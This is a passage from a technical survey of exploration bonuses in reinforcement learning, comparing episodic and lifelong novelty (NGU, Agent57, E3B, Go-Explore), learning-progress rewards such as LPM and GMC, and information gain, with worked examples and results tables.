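The bonus combines the square root of this estimate with the squared distance between f and μ, which is more reliable when n is small. If the outputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability, then μ = 0 and B = 1, so the estimate reduces to f². This is the coin-flip method described in the section on counting. Yang and colleagues report faster learning and higher final scores than RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Gravitar* and *Venture*, averaged over five runs. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the targets from a normal distribution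 instead. Its analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states, according to the paper.

Researchers now also use RND to discourage novelty. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. It may greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from the record, and it can't correct the error by trying the action. Subtracting the RND error from the estimated value of such actions keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. Jeong and colleagues list average scores, most of them taken from earlier papers, on 18 datasets of simulated running and walking. A standard algorithm scored 16.2 without a penalty and 82.5 with an RND penalty. Distributional RND raised the score to 85.9, and the wave target raised it to 87.8.

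Zanger and colleagues list further uses of RND in detecting unusual inputs and in continual learning, where a system learns a series of tasks. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) builds a reward for imitating an expert by applying distributional RND to the latent states of a world model. In exploration, some agents use RND to measure lifelong novelty and combine it with a memory of the current episode.

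## Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

Visit counts and random network distillation, as described so far, measure lifelong novelty, which is how new an observation is compared with everything the agent has seen in training. Episodic novelty considers only what the agent has seen in the current episode, so every place becomes new again when the next episode starts.

A lifelong novelty bonus disappears once a room is familiar, so the agent has no reason to go back, even if the room leads somewhere unexplored. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) calls this a fundamental limitation of such bonuses. The problem occurs even in a game that never changes, and it gets worse when a program generates a new level for every episode, because familiarity with one level may mean little in the next.

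### Three generated mazes

Suppose a program builds three mazes, each with a left room and a right room. It puts different pictures on the walls of each maze and hides the exit in one of the two rooms. In each maze, the agent enters the left room, then the right room, then the left room again. The table shows the counts after each visit.

| What the agent counts | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
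| Pictures, over its lifetime | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Positions, over its lifetime | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 6 |
| Positions, in this episode | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

With a bonus of 1/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to a position across all mazes, the agent receives 0.45 for its first visit to the left room of maze 3 and 0.41 for its second. By the thousandth maze, it receives 0.022 for each visit. The agent then has almost no reason to look in a room that may contain the exit, and no reason to prefer that room to one it has just searched.

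Lifelong picture counts avoid this only because no picture recurs in a later maze. Earlier mazes therefore add nothing to the lifelong counts, which equal the episodic counts.

Episodic novelty fails in a different situation, when the maze is always the same and an episode is only long enough to enter one room. If the exit is on the right, an agent that always goes left collects the full episodic bonus every time and never finds the exit. With a lifelong bonus, the bonus for the left room drops to 0.71 on the second visit while the bonus for the right room is still 1, so the agent tries the right room. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) makes the same argument with M corridors, where an agent with an episodic bonus has a 1/M chance of settling on the correct one.

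### Remembering what is within reach

Counting within an episode still requires the agent to recognize places. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) replaces the count with a memory of the episode and a network that estimates how far apart two observations are. An observation is novel if the agent would need more than k steps to reach it from any observation in the memory.

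The network trains on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience. Pairs at most k steps apart are examples of "reachable", and pairs much further apart are examples of "not reachable". During an episode, the network compares the current observation with each of the m stored ones and outputs scores c_1 to c_m between 0 and 1, where a high score means "reachable". The bonus is

b = α(h − F(c_1, …, c_m))

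where F takes the 90th percentile of the scores, because the maximum is too sensitive to a single mistake by the network. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, a score of 0.9 gives −0.4 and a score of 0.1 gives +0.4. The agent stores an observation only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the memory would always contain the previous observation, which is one step away, and nothing would ever be novel.

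Under this definition, the agent is no longer drawn to a television, since a new channel is only one step from the old one. Savinov and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated 3-D mazes, with 30 runs per method. When the goal was never in the starting room, PPO without a bonus scored 8.6, PPO with the ICM 11.2 and PPO with the reachability memory 24.7. Training the reachability network alongside the policy raised the score to 40.5.

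The ICM agent fired its gun until it ran out of ammunition, which was its equivalent of watching a noisy TV. With no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of area covered, compared with 191 for PPO without a bonus and 475 for the memory agent. Removing the gun hardly helped the ICM agent. Savinov and colleagues suspect that it then lingered near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

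### Impact and the episodic count

*RIDE* (2020), short for "rewarding impact-driven exploration", rewards actions that change the state a lot, as measured in learned features φ:

r_int = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_e(s_{t+1})

N_e counts how often the agent has met a state in the current episode. If opening a door changes the features by 2, the first opening gives a reward of 2, while walking into a wall gives none. The numerator, which is the size of the feature change, doesn't shrink as a model learns, so without the count an agent could open and close the door forever. With the count, if each opening leads to the same state, the hundredth gives a reward of 2/√100 = 0.2.

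In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the episodic count from RIDE and two similar methods, and all three failed to learn without it in a generated grid world. One of the two similar methods, NovelD, rewards a rise in RND error from one observation to the next, but only on the first visit to a state in the episode.

The count also made these methods fragile. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game *NetHack*, each observation includes a clock, so every state was unique and NovelD failed. Counting only the agent's position solved a navigation task but not one that required using an object, and counting the game's text messages did the reverse.

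### An ellipse in place of a count

E3B, the method Henaff and colleagues proposed instead, needs neither exact repeats nor a hand-picked feature. It learns features φ with an inverse model, as the ICM does, and computes

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ,  with C = λI + Σφ_iφ_iᵀ

The sum runs over the features φ_i of all earlier observations in the episode. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ makes C invertible. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, C contains the visit counts and the bonus is about 1/N_e.

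A two-dimensional case shows what happens between these extremes. Take λ = 1 and suppose the agent has met the features (1, 0) three times. Writing matrices row by row, C = [4 0; 0 1] and C⁻¹ = [0.25 0; 0 1]. An observation with features (0.6, 0.8) then earns 0.6² × 0.25 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.73. After the agent has met it,

C = [4.36 0.48; 0.48 1.64]  and  C⁻¹ ≈ [0.237 −0.069; −0.069 0.630].

| Features | Bonus before | Bonus after |
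|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.63 |

The bonus for (0, 1) has fallen by more than a third, even though the agent has never encountered it, because it points in a similar direction to (0.6, 0.8). In practice, the method uses 256 to 1,024 features and updates C⁻¹ directly at each step, which is about three times as fast as inverting C from scratch each time.

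E3B clearly beat the other methods over 16 MiniHack tasks as a whole, using raw observations that included the clock. A version that never reset C between episodes did much worse. In Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of building interiors, E3B agents trained without task reward revealed more of unfamiliar buildings than agents with ICM, RND or NovelD bonuses.

A novelty bonus that resets each episode competes with the task reward throughout training. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that neither E3B nor NovelD is "potential-based", the form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so either may change which policy is best. In an example from *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), an agent in an empty room gets a reward of 1 for stepping on a coin, which also ends the episode. If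 the episodic bonus is large enough, the agent's best policy is to avoid the coin and visit every other square.

### Never Give Up

The Never Give Up agent (NGU) combines both kinds of novelty and keeps a separate policy for the task. Its intrinsic reward is

r_int = r_episodic · min{max{α, 1}, 5}

The episodic part of the bonus works like 1/√n, with the count n replaced by a sum of similarities to the nearest memories from the current episode. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, and a memory at a typical distance adds about 0.001. If ten neighbours are all at a typical distance, the bonus is about 10. If one of them is an exact match instead, the bonus falls to about 1.

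The lifelong factor α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average. An error two standard deviations above average triples the episodic bonus. An error below average leaves the bonus unchanged, because the factor can't fall below 1. The agent therefore keeps its full episodic bonus, and with it an incentive to explore, even after everything has become familiar.

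To keep this permanent bonus from interfering with the task, one network learns 32 policies at once, each with its own bonus weight β between 0 and 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only to maximize the score, but it also uses what the network learns from the exploring policies.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the memory features in mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. The full agent explored each maze branch by branch. Agents with random features or RND alone learned to avoid touching the walls, which ended the episode, but didn't explore. They could keep seeing new pictures by just moving back and forth between two squares.

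The Atari results show what each kind of novelty contributes. Every agent below builds on R2D2, a variant of DQN that has a memory and learns from many games in parallel. Each agent trained on 35 billion frames. Scores are in thousands, averaged over three runs.

| Game | No bonus | Lifelong only | Episodic only | Both, one policy | Both, 32 policies | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 13.3 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
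| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2.3 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| *Private Eye* | 32.5 | 19.5 | 40.6 | 60.6 | 100.0 | 69.6 |
| *Solaris* | 6.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| *Venture* | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Lifelong novelty accounts for nearly all of the gain in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and episodic novelty accounts for all of it in *Pitfall!*. No earlier agent had scored above zero in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or special information. The full agent explored an average of 46 rooms per episode there and crossed 14 before its first reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that lifelong novelty hurts performance in *Pitfall!* because the rooms look alike, the on-screen timer makes familiar screens seem new, and RND agents tend to seek out danger. Combining lifelong and episodic novelty is the safest choice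 across the six games, but it is the outright best in only one.

In *Pong*, where points come often, the one-policy agent lost badly (−9.4) and the 32-policy agent won easily (19.6). This result supports keeping a policy that ignores novelty.

### Choosing how much to explore

NGU divides its practice equally among the 32 policies, whether or not they help, while Agent57 uses a multi-armed bandit to choose among them. Each policy has its own bonus weight and discount factor, and the bandit's reward for choosing it is the game score for that episode. The bandit uses a version of UCB that counts only recent episodes, since old scores go out of date as the agent improves. Agent57 also estimates intrinsic and extrinsic returns with separate networks, so that a large bonus doesn't interfere with learning from the score.

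Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games; NGU had beaten it on 51. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play, to pass it on *Skiing*. *Skiing* penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run, so the agent needs a very high discount factor, such as 0.9999, whereas NGU's highest was 0.997.

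Novelty explains only part of Agent57's performance. R2D2 with no intrinsic reward, but with a bandit that chose among discount factors, beat the benchmark on 54 games. Agent57 also learned slowly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 3,100 in *Alien* after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. That paper's own agent, MEME, scored 41,000 after 200 million frames.

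### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that can explore from places that are no longer novel, without using a novelty bonus. It keeps an archive of "cells", each a group of similar game states, along with a route to each cell. The algorithm picks a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then acts at random from there. It adds any new cells it finds to the archive. A second phase turns the best routes into a policy that can cope with variation.

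*TopoExplore* (2026), which changes how the algorithm picks cells, distinguishes two ways of returning to a cell. The simulator can restore the saved state, or the agent can replay the route, which works if the game is deterministic. Replaying uses up steps, so in an episode of 100 steps, returning to a cell 80 steps away leaves only 20 for exploring. The original algorithm picks cells using counts, including how often it has seen a cell and how often it has chosen that cell since last finding a new one.

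The archive is a lifelong memory, but the agent can still use a route after it becomes familiar. The method depends on the same places existing in later episodes, so an old route would be useless in newly generated levels. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) adapts the idea to language-model reasoning by returning to the points in an answer where the model's predictions were least certain and trying other continuations from there.

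### When each bonus wins

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu varied the number of maps while keeping the task the same. In MultiRoom, the agent has to cross six rooms with walls of lava to reach a goal. The lifelong bonus was 1/√N, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. The table shows the average reward over five runs for each bonus and, where they tested it, for the product of the two.

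| Task | Number of maps | What the agent counts | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | unlimited | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | unlimited | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | unlimited | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
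| Corridors | 1 | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The lifelong bonus based on position was useless with as few as ten maps. But when the agent counted messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus outperformed the episodic one, even though no map repeated. A message such as "The door opens!" indicates progress in every map, while a position is close to the goal in some maps and far from it in others.

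Whether a lifelong or an episodic novelty bonus works better depends on more than the number of levels. A lifelong bonus works when the same features lead to reward in every episode, because the agent eventually tries those features and finds the reward. If the rewarding features change between episodes, the agent may use up the bonus for a region before it encounters a map where that region matters. An episodic bonus encourages the agent to cover everything in every episode, which works only if the episode is long enough.

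The argument for combining the bonuses is that designers often can't tell in advance which case they face. Multiplying is better than adding because lifelong bonuses shrink during training and episodic ones don't. Suppose two rooms that the agent hasn't visited this episode have lifelong bonuses of 0.02 and 0.01, and each has an episodic bonus of 1. Adding gives 1.02 and 1.01, which are nearly equal, but multiplying gives 0.02 and 0.01, so the first room's bonus is twice the second's. The product also falls to zero when the agent returns to a room in the same episode.

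On 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's greatly improved the median score, while adding the two did not meaningfully improve it. In Habitat, however, the product did better than RND but worse than E3B alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where E3B did poorly, the product nearly matched RND.

### Distance in time

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, return to the idea of reachability, but they measure how far away a state is instead of only whether it is near. Let p(y|x) be the chance of finding the agent in state y at a random later moment after it starts from x, with earlier moments more likely. The distance is

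d(x, y) = log[p(y|y) / p(y|x)]

If p(y|y) is 0.1, the distance to y is 0.69 from a state x with p(y|x) = 0.05, and 4.6 from one with p(y|x) = 0.001. A network learns these distances by learning to tell whether two states come from the same run or were paired at random. The bonus is the shortest distance to the current state from any state in the episode's memory, so an exact repeat gets no bonus.

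In eight generated grid-world tasks, Jiang and colleagues' temporal-distance agent learned faster than agents with seven other bonuses. On the hardest task, it needed about half as much experience as NovelD, the next best. RND was almost useless on that task, and NGU also did poorly, perhaps because its designers tuned it for Atari. When the researchers added random noise to every observation, NovelD failed completely, E3B still worked reasonably well, and the temporal-distance agent did best. The noise did not depend on the agent's actions, so the test does not cover noise that an agent can switch on.

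### Episodic novelty in the four rooms

Suppose an episode in the four-room example lasts ten choices, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 the first time it enters each room in the episode. The agent won't get stuck in room B, because a second visit earns no bonus. But it also has no reason to visit room C more than once per episode, so it needs about 300 episodes to learn the pattern.

The pit is a bigger problem. Once the agent has entered A, B and C, only room D still gives a reward, so a well-trained agent ends every episode in the pit. Multiplying by a lifelong bonus doesn't prevent this, because even a tiny reward is more than the zero available elsewhere.

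With a reachability memory, the agent would have no such reason to enter the pit. All four rooms are one step from the hall, so after the first few steps none of them would count as novel. The agent would ignore the noise in room B, but it would also have no reason to learn the pattern in room C.

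## Learning progress as a reward

An agent that seeks learning progress gets reward for the improvement of its model instead of for the model's errors. In the simplest form, the reward is the fall in the forward model's error:

r_int = e_before − e_after

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for watching television static, because its prediction errors are large but never shrink. It also gets no reward in a place it already predicts perfectly.

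The table shows the reward in the four-room example, where e is the expected squared error on the next observation, just before and just after a visit.

| Room | First visit | After 100 visits | After 300 visits | Sum over all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| C | 0.0100 | 0.0037 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The rewards in room C add up to the agent's initial error, because the error after one visit is the error before the next. With γ = 0.99, staying in room C from the start is worth about 0.5. Staying in room B is worth nothing, whereas it was worth 100 when the reward was prediction error.

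Room D gives no reward because the agent makes no second observation there. Like prediction error, learning progress doesn't lead the agent to a door it has never tried, so the agent needs random steps or another bonus to find a promising room.

A real agent has to estimate these errors and measure improvement on observations other than the one it has just trained on. If it instead compares the error on its latest observation before and after training on that same observation, the error falls by about 1% every time, in room B as well as in room C. The agent then receives a reward of 0.01 on every visit to room B, indefinitely.

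### From reliability to compression

Schmidhuber's 1991 system rewarded gains in the reliability of its world model's predictions. He built it from four networks and trained it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action.

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. His formal theory of creativity and fun (Schmidhuber, 2010) has four ingredients: a world model that predicts or compresses the agent's history, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a reinforcement learner that turns the reward into behaviour. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because only the data it predicts wrongly needs to be stored. Compression progress is the number of bits the improved model saves on the same history.

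If room C has 100 lights, 300 visits produce 30,000 signs. An agent that has noticed the repetition can store 100 signs and an instruction to repeat them. The 300 signs from room B take about 300 bits under any model. The bit count must also include the size of the model, or a network that had memorized room B's signs would seem to have compressed them.

Compression progress compares both versions of the model on the same history, so a lucky run of easy observations doesn't count as learning. However, the agent has to store its history and process it again after each improvement.

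### Regions, robots and visit counts

An agent that averages its error over the whole world can tell that it is learning, but not where. If it visits rooms A, B and C in turn, its average error falls from 0.67 towards 0.33, but the average alone does not show that the improvement comes from room C. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner addressed this in 2007 with a robot learner called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) describes it as estimating how fast the prediction error is changing in each region of the space of sensor readings and movements.

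The approach belongs to developmental robotics, which studies robots that build up skills gradually. Ngo et al. (2013) describe the reward in this field as the expected improvement of the world model, which past improvement can only approximate. A robot with this reward should avoid both what it has mastered and what is still too hard. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a household robot that cannot learn to repair a cupboard until it can handle tools.

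Lopes and colleagues connected this work to the algorithms with optimism guarantees, which rely on visit counts. For each action in each state, their agent leaves out one observed outcome at a time, predicts it from the rest and averages the losses. It then repeats this without the last ten outcomes. The difference between the two averages estimates how much those ten outcomes helped prediction. The final measure, ζ, combines this difference with a margin for the estimate's uncertainty.

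One of their algorithms is R-max with ζ, the estimated learning progress, in place of the visit count, so an action remains "unknown" while ζ is above a threshold. The other adds a bonus of β/(1 + 1/√ζ). In an unchanging world with a finite list of states, the average estimated progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of visits. Setting ζ = 1/n² gives a bonus of β/(1 + n), the form of a count-based bonus Kolter and Ng proposed in 2009. Learning progress therefore behaves like a visit count unless the agent learns more or less than usual from each visit.

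They tested both algorithms in a grid of 25 states, some with very noisy transitions, over 20 runs:

- When the count-based agents had correct prior knowledge about the noise, the progress-based agents matched them with moderately more steps and no such knowledge.
- When that prior knowledge was wrong, the count-based agents no longer found the best policy, but the progress-based ones did.
- When a state on the best route changed after 900 steps, only the progress-based agents recovered.

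Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) could only partly reproduce these results because the original article left out details of the protocol. The published margin is also flawed because it uses the variance of single losses, which does not shrink as data accumulates. For a random state with two outcomes of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the square root of that variance settles at about 0.66, so the bonus for that state never disappears.

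### What people choose to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people respond to learning progress. The study analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned the answer.

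In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the food. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required combining two features. In the fourth, the answer was random, so it was like room B. Everyone practised each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal. Everyone received the same payment regardless of performance.

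The players who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Those without a goal spent the most turns on the easiest family (33%) and 23% on the random one. The instruction to learn evidently made some people persist with a task they could not learn.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a model in which the appeal of each family was

U = w_PC·PC + w_LP·LP

PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the player's last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the change in that proportion between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights on PC and LP can differ between players. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others. People seem to respond to progress without being told to, and they also seem to respond to difficulty.

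Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty. This fits the theory that following progress keeps learners from spending time on tasks they cannot learn. It does not show that following progress caused the higher mastery rate, because people who learn quickly also have more progress to respond to. The progress measure is also crude. If it splits the 15 turns roughly in half, luck alone will typically make the success rate on the random family differ by about 26 percentage points between the halves.

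Other experiments had similar results. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more learning progress there. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game chose activities that were newer and offered more learning progress.

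### Learning Progress Monitoring

Early work with deep networks gave learning progress less support. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared it with surprisal across a wide range of environments and found that both led to efficient exploration, especially surprisal.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to the idea, citing the experiment by Ten and colleagues as inspiration. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. The first is a forward model, whose error ε is the logarithm of its mean squared error. After each transition, the agent stores this error in a short queue. At regular intervals, the forward model trains on the agent's experience, and the second network, the error model g, trains on the queue. The errors in the queue come from the forward model before its latest update, so g learns what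 error the previous model would be expected to make. The reward is

r_int = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

where o_t is the observation, a_t is the action and ε_t is the current model's error. If the previous model's squared error would typically be 0.5 and the current one's is 0.4, the reward is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. On pure noise, g learns the usual size of the error, and the reward fluctuates around zero.

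The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the errors. In room C, where each visit removes 1% of the remaining error, the reward would be 0.01 on the first visit and the same after a thousand, when the error is only about 0.00004. An agent can therefore keep working on improvements too small to matter, though a little noise or rounding would eventually stop this.

#### The link to information gain

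Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, the amount by which data changes the agent's beliefs about its model. Their theorem proves that

r_int ≥ IG/c

for a positive constant c, and that under certain conditions the reward is zero exactly when the information gain IG is zero. This does not establish a monotone link, which would require a larger gain always to produce a larger reward.

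A counterexample that meets the theorem's assumptions needs only two candidate models, A and B, and c = 1. Suppose one agent thinks the models equally likely, and B has five times A's squared error on the agent's data. The reward is ½·log 5 = 0.80 and the information gain is 0.24. Another agent was already 90% sure of A, and on its data B has 10,000 times A's squared error. Its reward is higher, at 0.1·log 10,000 = 0.92, although its information gain is only 0.11, less than half the first agent's.

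The theorem's reward also differs from the algorithm's. It averages over all the models the agent considered possible before seeing the data, while g averages the recorded errors of a single previous model. The algorithm's reward can also be negative, unlike the theorem's. The support for LPM therefore comes from its experiments.

#### Tests with and without noise

The first test used handwritten digits. In one situation, an image of a zero always led to the same image again. In the other, an image of a one led to a random digit from two to nine. LPM's reward fell to zero in both after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, which subtracts predicted noise, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two situations differently until then. The temporal-distance bonus stayed higher for the random digits.

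The second test was a 3-D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. LPM visited the most places when a wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the temporal-distance agent visited the most, with 1,276. LPM was slightly behind at about 1,269, a figure calculated from the average of 1,347.6 that Hou and colleagues report for it over the three conditions.

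In MountainCar, an agent has to drive a car out of a valley. The noisy version adds a control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of 100 position-speed regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
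| Disagreement in an ensemble of models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Temporal distance | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| EME, another episodic bonus | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6% |
| Error in inverse features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but four of the other six methods covered more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's six-point lead over the ensemble with noise is also uncertain. If the spreads that Hou and colleagues report are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about seven points.

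On Atari, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. When idle actions produced random photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up and Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Under the same condition, the score of EME, the best method in ordinary *Space Invaders*, fell to zero. These results are good evidence that LPM resists noise, but weaker evidence about how well it handles hard exploration, since the classification described earlier lists *Space Invaders* as easy.

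In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. The researchers' own version of Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but Never Give Up's designers trained the original on 35 billion frames.

### When falling error is a poor guide

Measured progress is a small difference between two noisy numbers. Even after the model's prediction for room B has settled, it still varies around zero, typically by 0.05, and the squared error on each visit varies with it. The difference between the errors on two successive visits has a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the real progress in room C is never more than 0.01 per visit. Comparing the averages of two successive blocks of 100 visits reduces the noise to about 0.014, and room C's error falls by 0.40 between its first two blocks. But the agent then needs 200 visits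 to a room to get its first estimate.

Forgetting creates another difficulty, because neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train on something new. Suppose learning one room partly erases what the model knew about another. If the agent compares errors only before and after each stretch of practice, it is rewarded for relearning but not penalized for forgetting, which happens while it is elsewhere. If each return to a room reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent earns 0.4 each time and can alternate between the two rooms forever. An agent that can make its own puzzles has another way to keep earning reward.

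Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a rise in error should also attract the agent, so that it relearns when the world has changed or it has forgotten something. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory choices rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task. In another study on mental arithmetic, the absolute value of progress explained people's behaviour better than signed progress did.

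This is a good reason to notice rising errors, but simply taking the absolute value has drawbacks. In the example above, an agent rewarded for both forgetting and relearning would receive 0.8 per cycle instead of 0.4. Noise would also produce reward, because fluctuations that average zero have a positive average once their signs are removed. In room B, the absolute difference between successive errors averages about 0.08, eight times the maximum reward in room C.

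The error can also stay flat while the model learns. Suppose that in room C the model guesses a light's sign only when its prediction is at least halfway to +1 or −1, and the agent measures error as the share of lights the model has not guessed correctly. All the predictions improve from the first visit, but this measure stays at 100% for 138 visits and drops to zero on the next. An agent that expected steady progress would have left the room long before then. Blad and colleagues make the same objection about neural networks, whose error can stay level for a long time and then drop abruptly.

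### Measuring change inside the model

Blad and colleagues propose measuring progress in the model's parameters instead of its errors. When a network trains on an observation, it calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Momentum is a running average of past gradients. If successive observations push a parameter in the same direction, its momentum builds up, and if they push it in random directions, the pushes cancel. The reward for an observation, called Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), is

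r_int = (1/√d)·Σ|g_i·m_i/s_i|

Here g_i is the observation's gradient for parameter i, m_i is the momentum, s_i is a scale that makes parameters comparable, and d is the number of parameters. In room C, every visit pushes each prediction the same way. In room B, the pushes are about +1 or −1 at random. With the decay rate that Blad and colleagues use, their long-run average is typically only about 0.02, but the agent still has to visit room B repeatedly before the pushes cancel.

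In the first experiments, which involved no navigation, an agent chose which group of images a classifier would train on next. The groups contained one, two, three and four classes. In one version, each image kept an arbitrary label from its group, which the classifier could memorize. In the other, the label changed at random each time, so between 0% and 75% of the labels in a group were noise. The table shows the classifier's total error over training, relative to choosing groups at random, for two image datasets.

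| Signal | Fixed labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 | Random labels, MNIST | Random labels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Change in error | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| GMC | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Noise harmed prediction error but not GMC, which was also steadier than a direct measure of the change in error. With random labels, however, GMC did about as well as choosing groups at random, and with fixed labels it did slightly worse than prediction error.

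The second experiment gives stronger support. Blad and colleagues replaced the reward in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and left its networks unchanged. The agent had to cross a chain of two, three, four or six rooms, seeing only what was in front of it. With six rooms, the ordinary module had almost no advantage over an agent without curiosity, while the version with the GMC reward still solved the task. Each result is an average over 50 runs. The agent with the ordinary module spent most of its steps turning around, because each turn revealed what its forward model could not have predicted from the previous view.

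These experiments show that GMC resists noise, but they don't test the reply to the flat-error objection. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that in the image tests GMC chose groups in the same order as a measure based on changes in error. They leave to future work the cases where the two differ, and they did not compare GMC with LPM on the chain of rooms. GMC also rewards any lasting change in the model, including memorizing facts that are useless for the task.

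## Information gain and disagreement between models

An agent can measure learning progress only after it has learned something. Expected information gain is a forecast of how much the agent would learn from an observation it hasn't made yet. To calculate it, the agent has to know how unsure it is about its model. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several models on the same experience and compare their predictions.

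### Total uncertainty minus noise

Let w be the unknown parameters of the true world model, and let h be the next observation, or its features, after a given action in a given state. The entropy H(w) measures the agent's uncertainty about w, and H(w|h) is the uncertainty that will remain on average once the agent has seen h. The expected information gain is the difference, H(w) − H(w|h).

A neural network can have millions of weights, so these two entropies are impractical to compute. But there are two ways to add up the uncertainty about w and h together:

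H(w) + H(h|w) = H(h) + H(w|h)

Rearranging the terms gives

I(h;w) = H(w) − H(w|h) = H(h) − H(h|w)

The last expression can be computed from predictions alone. H(h) is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. H(h|w) is the average uncertainty due to noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the true model. Subtracting this from H(h) leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

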